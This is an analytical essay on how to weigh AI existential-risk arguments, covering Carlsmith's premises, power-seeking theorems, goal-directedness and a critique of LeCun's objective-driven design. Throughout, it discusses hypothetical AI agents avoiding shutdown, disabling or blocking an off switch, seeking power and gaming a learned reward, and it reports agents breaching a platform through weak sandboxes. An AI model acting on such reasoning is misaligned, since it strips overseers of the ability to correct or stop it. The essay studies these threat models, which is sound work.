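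In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2010) separates the confidence a model produces from the confidence a person should have after allowing for flaws in the model. Suppose a model gives an election candidate 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning, and you know nothing else about the race. Without the model you would have said 50 percent, so any doubt about it should pull you back towards 50, even though a bug in the model might conceivably mean the true figure is higher. This reasoning answers the objection that a flawed argument is as likely to have overstated a risk as to have understated it.

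An argument you trust at 99 percent can therefore cut your earlier probability by a factor of a hundred at most, if its failure would return you to where you started. Alexander gives the exception of a lottery with a billion players, where each ticket has about a one-in-a-billion chance because a mistake about how the lottery works is no more likely to favour your ticket than anyone else's. A low probability needs correcting only if an argument lowered it from a higher one.

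### When dismissal is justified

Dismissing a forecast means acting as if the event will not happen. That is reasonable when P(X) is below some threshold *t*, which depends on the stakes. In the simplest case, a precaution costs C and would certainly prevent a loss of L, so it is worth taking when P(X) exceeds C/L. A precaution that costs a thousandth of the loss it prevents has a threshold of 0.1 percent.

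Dismissal is therefore justified exactly when

P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A) < *t*.

Neither term can be negative, so each must be below *t*. If the probability is 30 percent when the warning's model is right, and the threshold is 0.1 percent, then credence in the model must be below a third of one percent and the residual probability must be below roughly 0.1 percent. Someone who is 95 percent sure that the model is wrong still gets 1.5 percent from the first term alone, which is fifteen times the threshold. Someone with only 0.1 percent credence in the model gets 0.03 percent from that term and can dismiss the warning if the residual is under about 0.07 percent.

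So we can dismiss the concerns only if both the credence in the model and the residual probability are low relative to the stakes. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) states the general principle that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. But the threshold also depends on what we would give up by taking the precaution, so a risk may be too small to justify halting AI development but large enough to justify research into it.

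### Where the residual probability comes from

Nobody has measured the residual probability of an AI catastrophe, so it is easy to suspect people of choosing whatever number suits them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best case against such figures in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact from physics and thousands of small impacts. Extinction by AI resembles no past event, and no comparable theory describes it, so forecasters have to rely on judgement.

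Estimates of the risk differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median was 3 percent for these experts and 0.38 percent for people with a strong record in forecasting other events. Such a record is weak evidence of accuracy on this question. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. Under one standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

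They also object that no model can estimate the formula's P(not A), which is the probability that the model itself is wrong, or its P(X | not A), which is the risk if the model is wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that both numbers are guesses. But a critic who refutes a warning and then acts as if the danger is gone is guessing too, because this treats the remaining probability as zero, which is harder to defend than most other guesses. Price adds that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement, since doing nothing is also a choice.

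*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends that assessors state a range, such as 25 to 50 percent, and describe the knowledge behind it and how strong that knowledge is. In the illustrative warning, if credence in the model runs from 5 to 40 percent and the residual probability from 0.5 to 10 percent, the total runs from about 2 to 18 percent. Even the low end is above a threshold of 0.1 percent, so anyone who accepts these ranges cannot dismiss the warning at that threshold. A sceptic who rejects them has to argue for lower ones.

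A range of 2 to 18 percent is still too wide to settle how much a government should spend or which freedoms it should restrict. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest here. They accept AI risk forecasting as research but object to its use in public policy, because a government that imposes burdensome rules owes the public a better explanation than a guess.

Asking language models for the probability doesn't solve the problem. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found that the models' answers cluster around that figure, while human experts' answers do not. The models were trained on overlapping collections of human writing, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges.

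### Pascal's mugging

If a refuted warning always keeps some probability, high enough stakes may seem to make any alarming claim worth taking seriously. *Pascal's mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes the extreme case. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an astronomical number of people if you refuse. However small a probability you give his threat, he can name a number of victims large enough that paying seems to have the higher expected value.

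Ord and colleagues answered a version of this objection, that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil. They replied that nobody knows of a way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. Similarly, the mugger's word is the only reason to connect your five dollars with anyone's death, so if you disregard it, paying him is no safer than refusing. A warning about AI can still have support after one argument for it fails, because companies are trying to build AGI and there are several arguments that it could be hard to control.

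The probabilities also differ in size. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely insure against or try to prevent one-in-a-million risks. The tournament's skilled forecasters, who were much less worried than the AI experts, still gave a median almost four thousand times that. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* notes that people sometimes misapply the term to any case with high stakes, whatever its probability.

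This doesn't show where the line falls. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* suggests a way to define a cut-off for ignoring probabilities, but describes it as still somewhat arbitrary. Kent proposes a more practical check. Before a tiny probability of a huge loss sways you, you should have a defensible lower bound on the probability and an upper bound on the loss, and look for other hypotheses whose probability times impact is just as large. If a warning comes without that lower bound, you have no more reason to spend money on it than to pay the mugger.

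### The burden of proof

Critics also argue that whoever predicts a catastrophe must prove it. In the version Truong and colleagues reconstruct from an interview with the investor Marc Andreessen, extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and the claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary but nobody can test it, so it is unfounded speculation.

An unsupported claim loses a debate, but in a forecast it returns to its prior probability, the one it had before anyone argued for it, which may be low but is rarely zero. Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, restates the burden of proof in these terms. A founder who says her startup will be the next Google needs very strong evidence because almost none of the many startups with that ambition achieve it.

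The prior for AI depends heavily on the comparison. If you treat this century as one among all those in human history and a future of equal length, the chance that it is the most important is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Karnofsky also cites a 2021 report's estimate of a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2100, based on little more than how long and how hard people had been trying to build it. These are priors for different events, and neither is a prior for catastrophe, but they show that calling a claim extraordinary doesn't settle how much evidence it needs.

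Price thinks the burden of proof should fall more heavily on those who dismiss the risk. Criminal courts place it on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is such a serious harm. Emergency rooms do the reverse with suspected heart attacks, accepting many false alarms to avoid missing a real one. Wrongly ignoring an existential risk would be the worst mistake of all, so Price sets an extremely high bar for dismissing one.

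His argument works well for precautions that do little harm if they prove unnecessary, such as research and monitoring. It is weaker for a ban on releasing certain AI models, because a mistaken ban also does harm, and he says little about that. The burden of proof should therefore depend on the proposed action. Andreessen's complaint about testing applies to both sides, because a promise that AGI will be safe can't be tested until AGI exists either. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent also needs evidence for the model behind that number.

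## Restate the concern without naming an architecture

If a warning assumes a particular design, doubt about that design makes the warning less likely to be true. Defenders of the alignment concern have tried to avoid this problem with architecture-neutral arguments, whose premises describe what a system can do or how it behaves, but not how it works inside. An argument about "anything that makes plans" applies to more systems than one about a logical reasoner with a goal written in code, but some of its premises still limit which systems it applies to.

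### Goals and the means to them

The best-known attempt is Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which combines the orthogonality thesis with the instrumental convergence thesis. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. For example, a highly intelligent machine could have making paper clips as its only final goal. Neither thesis mentions symbols, neural networks or code.

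The orthogonality thesis counters the reassurance that a clever enough machine would see what is right and do it, but it is only a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version by showing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. One of his examples is AIXI, a theoretical agent that nobody could build. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, credits the philosopher David Chalmers with the point that intelligence and goals might still be strongly correlated in the systems people build.

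According to *Bostrom on superintelligence 1* (2014), Bostrom also seems to assume that someone could program a superintelligence with stable and overwhelming final goals. Loosemore's swarm relaxation design might have no such goal.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often make under the name of instrumental convergence:

- Goal realization: some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
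- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point about countries. A state can seek power without wiping out all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about the people in them. The warning therefore applies only to agents whose other values are too weak to restrain them. Even the modest claim about goal realization is less clear than it looks, because it requires an account of what it means to promote a goal, as Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*.

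### Danger without goals

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe the danger without relying on goals. They use a property they call prepotence to identify existential risks "even as AI paradigms might shift". An AI technology is prepotent, roughly, if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and humanity could not stop it. A network of automated mines and factories that kept expanding would qualify, even if nothing in it resembled a mind.

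This definition refers only to effects, so it applies to almost any design. But it achieves that breadth by making the danger part of the definition. Everyone can agree that an unstoppable transformation of the Earth would be risky and still disagree about whether anyone will build something that causes one. A forecast also needs a mechanism, such as firms competing to automate faster than anyone can check the results, and that mechanism depends on its own assumptions.

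### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He tried to avoid relying on utility maximisation and focused on systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
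- Strategic awareness: those models represent reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

He calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They need not be AGI, since superhuman ability at some powerful tasks is enough. He also doesn't assume that they maximise expected utility, have simple or constant objectives, plan all the time, or keep learning after deployment. An APS system could consist of many parts that do no planning themselves. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, is a planner by his definition but lacks strategic awareness, because it models only the board. A language model that writes a business plan on request doesn't count as a planner unless it produces the plan to further some objective of its own.

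Carlsmith's argument covers the period up to 2070. He gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% |
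| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say over $1 trillion in total. | 65% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% |

The total is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

Carlsmith called this figure highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent. Modest changes can double the estimate, such as raising premises 3 and 5 from 40 to 57 percent each.

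A critic can change the probability of one premise in the table and see how the total changes. Someone who expects firms to rely on specialised tools might lower premise 2 from 80 to 20 percent, which would reduce the total to about 1.3 percent. Carlsmith accepts that many tasks, such as translation, don't seem to require planning or strategic awareness, and that APS systems might never become an important part of the economy. But he also argues that planning is useful for many of the tasks people want done, and that the most efficient way to train a capable system may produce a planner even if other designs would work.

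Carlsmith's 5 percent covers only this route to catastrophe, so a total for AI would have to add the probability of the others. His argument still depends on the idea of a system that plans in pursuit of objectives, and he lists confusion about this idea among the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead.

### What the power-seeking theorems count

Carlsmith's premises about power-seeking rely on instrumental convergence, which he defends informally. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove a version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

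A small example shows the idea. Shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on lets an agent choose any of three others. Suppose the agent's values for the four outcomes are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, and

P(staying on is best) = 3/4.

If staying on led to 99 outcomes, the probability would be 99 percent. Staying on usually wins because it keeps more outcomes within reach.

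Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, which consist of a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A policy tells the agent what to do in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward. They define the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(*s*) − R(*s*)],

where V*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards, R(*s*) is the reward for starting there, and E is an average over possible reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting R(*s*) removes the part the agent cannot control, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an inescapable shutdown state has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of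 two places has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3.

The theorems are about "most" reward functions, and Turner and colleagues define "most" by counting the ways to rearrange rewards among outcomes. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 10 and three other outcomes, which all require staying on, at 5, 3 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign those numbers to the four outcomes. Six give shutdown the 10, and the other 18 give it to an outcome that requires staying on. For any four starting numbers, staying on is optimal in at least as many arrangements as shutdown is. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. Most reward functions make it optimal for such an agent to avoid any one inescapable state if it could settle in at least two others. Designers often represent shutdown as an inescapable state,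 so optimal agents tend to avoid it.

Now suppose that training makes compliance with shutdown the top-ranked outcome in 90 percent of cases. Then

P(staying on is best) = 1 − 0.9 = 0.1,

whether staying on leads to three outcomes or three million. The vote is still 18 to 6, but the arrangements are no longer equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some arrangements may be likelier than others in practice. They add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

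The 90 percent may also apply only to situations that resemble training. If a fifth of situations are so unfamiliar that the agent's values there are like random draws again, staying on is best in 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 23 percent of cases. The theorem doesn't determine the size of that fraction, which depends on how training generalises. Researchers have to study that in trained networks.

### Dropping the optimal agent

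Real systems don't find the best policy in complicated environments, so a critic could object that the theorem doesn't apply to them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) answers this objection by replacing optimality with a weaker property, retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever its settings lead to the first set, rearranging them would lead to the second. The settings can be a reward function or any other numbers that affect the choice.

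In the example from the video game Pac-Man, going left means immediate death to a ghost, while going right leads to a cherry or an apple. If the player values the three outcomes at 10, 5 and 0 in some order, two of the six possible orders rank the ghost highest and four rank a fruit highest. In each order that ranks the ghost highest, swapping the ghost's value with that of either fruit makes that fruit the highest-valued outcome.

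The proof needs only these swaps. The player doesn't have to pick the best outcome, as long as each setting that leads to the ghost has distinct counterparts that lead to a fruit. Turner and Tadepalli also describe a player with no values at all, which goes to the ghost if a dial reads 1 and to a fruit if it reads 2 through 6, so it survives in five of the six settings. A player that always walks into the ghost isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

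Defenders can use this to argue for the concern without assuming a particular design. People want general-purpose AI because they can direct it to many different tasks, and such a system is probably retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room, so changing the reward can't send it elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, can probably be redirected. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will eventually produce agents that can be redirected towards outcomes that require real power.

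The theorem is so general that its conclusion is rather weak. A Pac-Man player that picks one of the three outcomes at random also "tends to seek power" in this sense, because it survives two-thirds of the time.

The result also depends on what the settings control. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge will die unless its first move is to climb down a ladder, which is one of five possible moves. If the system chooses by the reward attached to each move, then under most settings it will pick one of the other four, and the player will die. It will usually climb down if it chooses by where the player will be a thousand steps later. The conclusion about survival therefore requires a system whose choices depend on distant outcomes, which is close to what Carlsmith means by planning. Turner and Tadepalli agree that the results are less worrying for systems that are retargetable only over actions.

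### What the theorems do not show

Both papers say they do not prove that future AI systems will seek power. The earlier one cautions that real agents often see only part of their environment and rarely learn optimal policies. It only conjectures that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others. The later one notes that reward changes a network during training but doesn't guarantee that the trained network will pursue reward. Even if most reward functions favour staying on, most trained agents might not.

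More power in their sense isn't always better for the agent, either. In one of their examples, a route that keeps three endings open has a power of 3/4 and a route that keeps two open has a power of 2/3, but the first route is optimal in only a third of cases, because in the rest it is a detour. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal but doubts that the claim is much use for prediction, since an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they give.

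In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random and works out what it would tend to choose. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping the same desires, and keeping options open. These are weaker than a drive to take over. Disempowering humanity might even close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Similarly, in the small example, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be best, and staying on is favoured only because three of them require it. This gives a reason to expect the agent to stay on, but not to expect any particular action afterwards.

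A defender can reply that control gained early would help with many later plans, so an agent with almost any goal should take it. That is plausible when taking control is easy and safe. When people would fight back, the outcome is uncertain, and the bias towards leaving less to chance may count against trying.

In another recent paper, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, an AI could let people change its goals without being irrational. But it might still resist, for the same reason a happiness maximiser would keep its goal while redesigning itself.

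One of Thorstad's three objections to the argument from the theorems is that avoiding shutdown would explain why people couldn't stop a dangerous system, but not why the system was dangerous in the first place. A machine that wants to keep making tea might resist shutdown without wanting to rule anyone. This is correct, but people would also use shutdown to deal with most other faults, so a system that resists it could make a small fault permanent.

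His best objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep. The agent can enter this network but never leave it. If there are nine of these states and three outcomes of staying on, entering Dreamland is best in 9 out of 12 cases. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would go there, and engineers would have an easy solution. A defender could reply that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting as one outcome. But the defender would then be judging which differences the agent cares about instead of counting states, and would have to do the same for the outcomes of staying on.

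Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Suppose someone could help an old lady across the street or rob her. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more arrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make a decent person more likely to commit a crime. He expects a superintelligence to have at least a "significant, if imperfect" ability to learn values, and to learn them in reasonably well-chosen environments. As part of his evidence, he told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused. A model's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of how a much more capable agent would act.

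He may be right about how well AI systems will learn values, but his reassurance also depends on an assumption about how people will build and train them. Thorstad himself concludes that assumptions about architecture may play a major role in some power-seeking arguments, and that the theorems need further assumptions about learning and training before they imply much about behaviour.

### The dispute over goal-directedness

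Apart from prepotence, the arguments that forecast power-seeking in real systems rely at some point on the assumption that the system has a goal or something like one. Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, has questioned how much an argument can rest on the word "goal". Carlsmith cites her example of a fire, which reliably brings about the same kind of outcome and so meets many proposed definitions of agency, although nobody thinks it has plans.

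In her 2022 essay *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace accepted that there is economic pressure to build systems that get things done, but doubted that these systems must pursue one goal at the expense of everything else. They might behave purposefully in most situations by following habits and local rules, without ranking outcomes consistently. Inconsistent preferences can put a system at a disadvantage, which gives it some reason to fix them, but fixing one inconsistency may create another, so the process may not end in a utility maximiser.

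Carlsmith's definition already allows for much of this. He requires only that a system be close enough to a planner for us to predict its behaviour by treating it as one. People often act on habit, but we can still predict that someone who has bought a ticket to New York will pack a bag and get to the airport. Likewise, a system that plans only when a task requires planning could notice during that task that shutdown would prevent it from finishing. Whether it would act on this depends on how much weight it gives to finishing. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* similarly concludes that the strength of the convergence argument depends on an AI's likely goals and on how rational it is.

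Grace's doubts therefore count more against the claim that a planner would go to extremes than against the claim that engineers will build planners. In Carlsmith's table, they apply mainly to premises 3 and 4.

### When the neutral version fails

A neutral restatement can be too weak to support the original forecast. Some AI systems would very likely have a reason to gain power, but the risk of catastrophe could still be tiny, since they might also have better reasons not to, or people might stop them. A writer can defend that modest claim against critics and then return to the forecast that humanity will lose control, as if the defence had covered both. Readers can check for this by estimating how likely the catastrophe is if only the neutral premises are granted. On Carlsmith's figures, the catastrophe he describes has about a 10 percent chance of happening if APS systems will be feasible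 and people will have strong incentives to build them, because his probabilities for the remaining four premises multiply to about 10 percent.

The restatement can also bring the old design back through the word "goal", which has several meanings.

| Meaning of "goal" | Example | What it implies about shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome the system tends to produce | A fire that burns wood | Nothing |
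| A target within one task | A Go program trying to win a game | A reason to avoid shutdown during the task, if the system knows about the switch |
| A lasting aim that guides plans across many tasks | A person saving for a house | A reason that other aims can outweigh |
| An aim that outranks everything else | The paper-clip machine | A reason that nothing outweighs |

We can easily show that AI systems will have goals in one of the weaker senses, but catastrophe follows most easily from goals in the strongest sense. An argument that starts with a weaker sense and ends with the strongest assumes a machine with a single dominant aim, which is much of what Loosemore's targets assumed. Replacing "goal" at each step with the meaning the argument needs there will expose the change in meaning.

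Reassurances can rest on the same mistake in reverse. Some people say that AI is only a tool and has no desires, so it cannot want to stay on. They may be right that it has no lasting aims, but it could still act to stay on, just as a Go program defends its stones without having desires.

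## Apply the concern to a rival design

People who say that alignment concerns assume the wrong model of AGI usually prefer another model. A second test of whether a concern depends on a model is to go through the premises of the warning and ask which part of the critic's preferred design would make each one true or false. If that design satisfies every premise, the warning doesn't depend on the mistaken model. If it violates one, the critic has found a kind of AGI that the warning doesn't cover, and the question becomes whether people will build that kind.

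The test only works on a design that somebody has described in some detail. LeCun has published one.

### How LeCun's agent would choose an action

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, described an agent that learns how the world works mostly by watching it and plans by predicting what its actions would lead to. Four parts do most of the work:

- The world model predicts how a situation would change if the agent took a given series of actions. It predicts abstract features, so it might foresee that a cup will fall without working out every pixel of the fall.
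- The intrinsic cost gives each situation a number for the agent's immediate discomfort. Engineers fix this part in advance, and learning cannot alter it.
- The critic is a trained network that estimates how much intrinsic cost lies further ahead.
- The actor proposes actions and revises them to lower the expected cost.

Another module, the configurator, sets up the rest for the task at hand. The cost of a situation *s* is

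C(*s*) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(*s*) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(*s*),

where each ICᵢ is a built-in drive, each TCⱼ is one of the critic's learned estimates, and the configurator sets the weights u and v.

To plan, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the situations that would follow, and the cost module adds up their costs. The actor then adjusts the sequence until it finds one with a low total cost. It carries out only the first action or two before observing its situation again and replanning. Engineers have long used this method, called model-predictive control, to control machines. The agent can also train a faster network to copy the results of its planning, so that it can perform a familiar task without planning each time.

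Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room where someone is sitting. The direct route has a penalty of 1 for effort and 4 for brushing past the person, 5 in total. The longer route around the person has a penalty of 3 for effort, so the robot takes the first step of that route.

The critic learns from memory by comparing its estimate for an earlier situation with the intrinsic cost that followed, then adjusting itself to reduce the squared difference. If a robot has often run out of power after leaving the last socket behind, its critic will learn to predict a high cost as the robot leaves, long before the battery is empty.

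LeCun admits that much of this is still missing. He calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the proposal and describes planning at several levels of detail as largely unsolved.

LeCun's design is only a sketch, but it fits the old warnings surprisingly well. Minimising a total cost is the same as maximising its negative, so this agent is close to a utility maximiser, limited by how well it predicts and searches. It is also a planner in Carlsmith's sense. Anyone who rejects the warnings on the grounds that real AI will not maximise a score should find this design less comforting than LeCun does.

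### Why LeCun expects it to be safe

LeCun first separates intelligence from motivation. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate. In his architecture, the drives come from the intrinsic cost, which engineers write. He wants it to stay fixed to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors".

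In later talks, LeCun has called the approach objective-driven AI. The system acts only to meet its objectives, some of which are guardrails. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* counts both damage to the agent and breaking hard-coded behavioural constraints as forms of discomfort. The 2022 paper suggests assigning a high cost to using dangerous tools.

A guardrail works in simple cases. The delivery robot described earlier had an expected score of 7.2 if it left its off switch alone and 9 if it disabled it. If engineers subtract 5 points for disabling the switch, the expected score for that option falls to 4 and the robot leaves the switch alone. But suppose the robot could also strap the parcel over the switch so that no passer-by can reach it. If the guardrail doesn't cover this way of disabling the switch, its expected score is still 9.

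LeCun prefers objectives to hand-written behaviour partly because an agent with an objective can adapt when conditions change, whereas a fixed routine fails. This adaptability is an advantage, but it also helps the agent find options that its guardrail doesn't block.

The formula also has a gap, because the configurator changes the weights on the built-in drives from task to task, even though the drives themselves are fixed. If it cut the weight on brushing past people to a quarter of its value, the direct route across the room would cost 2 instead of 5, and the robot would take it. Engineers could close this gap by fixing the weights on guardrails as well, though LeCun does not say in his paper that they should.

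### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how AGI will work. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he objects to the contents of the intrinsic cost, which LeCun covers in only a few sentences.

He starts with three of the drives LeCun suggests. An agent that dislikes a low battery has a reason to secure its own power supply in case people refuse to recharge it. An agent that dislikes pain has a reason to make sure nobody can hurt it, and a curious one has a reason to stop depending on people for new experiences. All three agents would gain from more control over their situation. LeCun also suggests rewarding the agent for influencing the world, which encourages it to seek control even more directly.

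Leaving those drives out may not solve the problem. Byrnes argues that the agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and that useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, cause the same trouble through instrumental convergence. Treating the agent well may not be enough either. People can be excellent colleagues even though they feel hunger and pain, but most people also care about others for their own sake. Someone who doesn't may return kindness only as long as it benefits them.

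LeCun wants to include social drives, such as enjoying praise and finding human pain unpleasant. Byrnes had to guess how engineers would build them. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether anyone nearby is joyful or in pain. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings. Engineers then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost module.

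If the agent strapped people to beds and kept them on heroin, they might deliriously thank it. The agent would have company, joy and praise, and nobody would be in pain, so the network might give this scene an excellent score. Byrnes sees no strong reason to expect the agent to avoid everything of this kind, though he does not claim that it would necessarily do this, just as he is not trying to get heroin himself.

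More generally, he argues that both the frozen network, which scores how well people are doing, and the critic, which has to judge plans nobody has tried, must give sensible answers in situations unlike any they trained on. The agent's planning makes their errors more dangerous because it searches for the plan with the best score, which may score well only because of such an error.

Suppose the critic correctly estimates the costs of 999 out of 1,000 possible plans, all between 5 and 10. The remaining plan would be a disaster with a true cost of 50, but the critic estimates its cost at 2. An agent that considers ten plans at random has a 1 percent chance of finding the disastrous plan, while one that considers all 1,000 will always choose it. Better planning therefore makes the outcome worse unless the critic improves too.

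Freezing the intrinsic cost stops the drives from drifting, but it does not solve this problem, because it also preserves any mistakes they began with and the critic still has to keep learning. The cost module also receives information only from perception and the world model, so if the agent arranges never to find out that someone is suffering, that suffering does not raise its intrinsic cost.

### Repairs to the design

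One commenter objected that LeCun's cost module would receive the world model's abstract features rather than raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might help the frozen network with unfamiliar situations, but he thought it would make the ratings harder to collect. If someone feels physically well but is distressed, the features might reflect only the aspect the agent is attending to, and a human rater could not easily tell which. The world model also keeps learning, so the meaning of its features may change while the network that uses them stays the same.

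The commenter suggested that the world model should learn very slowly, perhaps changing only between released versions, and that other networks could translate its contents into readable text. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) develops similar changes to H-JEPA, the layered version of LeCun's world model. Slower learning would give people time to check the agent, but LeCun wanted to build a machine that picks up new skills as quickly as people do. A developer in a hurry would therefore be tempted to skip this change.

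A later proposal was to train the agent on the outputs of a language model that plays the part of a well-behaved agent. This uses the ability that impressed Barnett, since a language model's judgment of a heroin ward can be better than one based on five ratings of a video frame. It should reduce the number of mistakes, but a planner that searches hard enough may still find those that remain.

Byrnes thinks motivation deserves different treatment from the other gaps in LeCun's paper, although LeCun could also object that every part is sketchy because the paper sets out a vision, not a blueprint. If biologists proposed to engineer a new intelligent species and left for later whether it would care about people, we would want them to stop until they had an answer. If AI researchers leave motivation for later, they might learn to build a capable agent before they learn to build a kind one. Byrnes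 accepts that human kindness suggests a solution exists, but that kindness may depend on growing up in a human body among other people.

The heroin example is weaker than the solar-cell argument because it depends on Byrnes's guess about how engineers would build the social drives, and LeCun could say that he meant something else. Together, the two arguments show that LeCun's design has an unsolved alignment problem. They don't show how likely engineers would be to fail to solve it, or that people couldn't stop an agent that went wrong.

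LeCun can reply that early versions will make these mistakes while they are still weak and easy to correct. Byrnes doubts that corrections would be enough, because nobody knows how to make a network reliable on inputs that a capable system has chosen because the network gets them wrong. Here they disagree about how much engineers can learn about a strong agent's failures from a weak agent's.

Byrnes adds that each way of building AGI has its own alignment problem. He considers most research on aligning language models irrelevant to agents like the one LeCun proposes. If LeCun is right that language models won't lead to AGI, developers may have to discard some of today's safety methods. They would still face the alignment concern, with fewer known ways to address it.

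### LeCun's position in 2026

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that LeCun had explained at the RAISE conference why he left Meta to build world models at his start-up, AMI. The company has not shown a product. *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, the Saudi newspaper Okaz's summary of a TechCrunch report, says that AMI co-founder Michael Rabbat described the company as still researching and building, and gave no product plans or timetable.

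Some parts of the design work. Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on more than a million hours of video, in June 2025, while LeCun was still there. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan the movements of a robot arm. A person supplied a picture of the desired result, and the system searched for movements that it predicted would bring the scene closer to the picture. This is good evidence that the planning loop can work, but it doesn't test fixed drives or guardrails, because the system's only objective was to reduce the distance from the picture.

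LeCun has remained confident after the incidents of 2026. Forlini asked him about OpenAI's agents, which had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. He called such incidents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. He added that the agents were doing exactly what they had been asked to do. If so, the episode weakens the case for safety through objectives, because a system can do what it was asked and still cause harm that nobody asked for. A better objective or a guardrail would have to prevent that. He also said that many AI labs don't understand cybersecurity. Those labs might not write good guardrails either.

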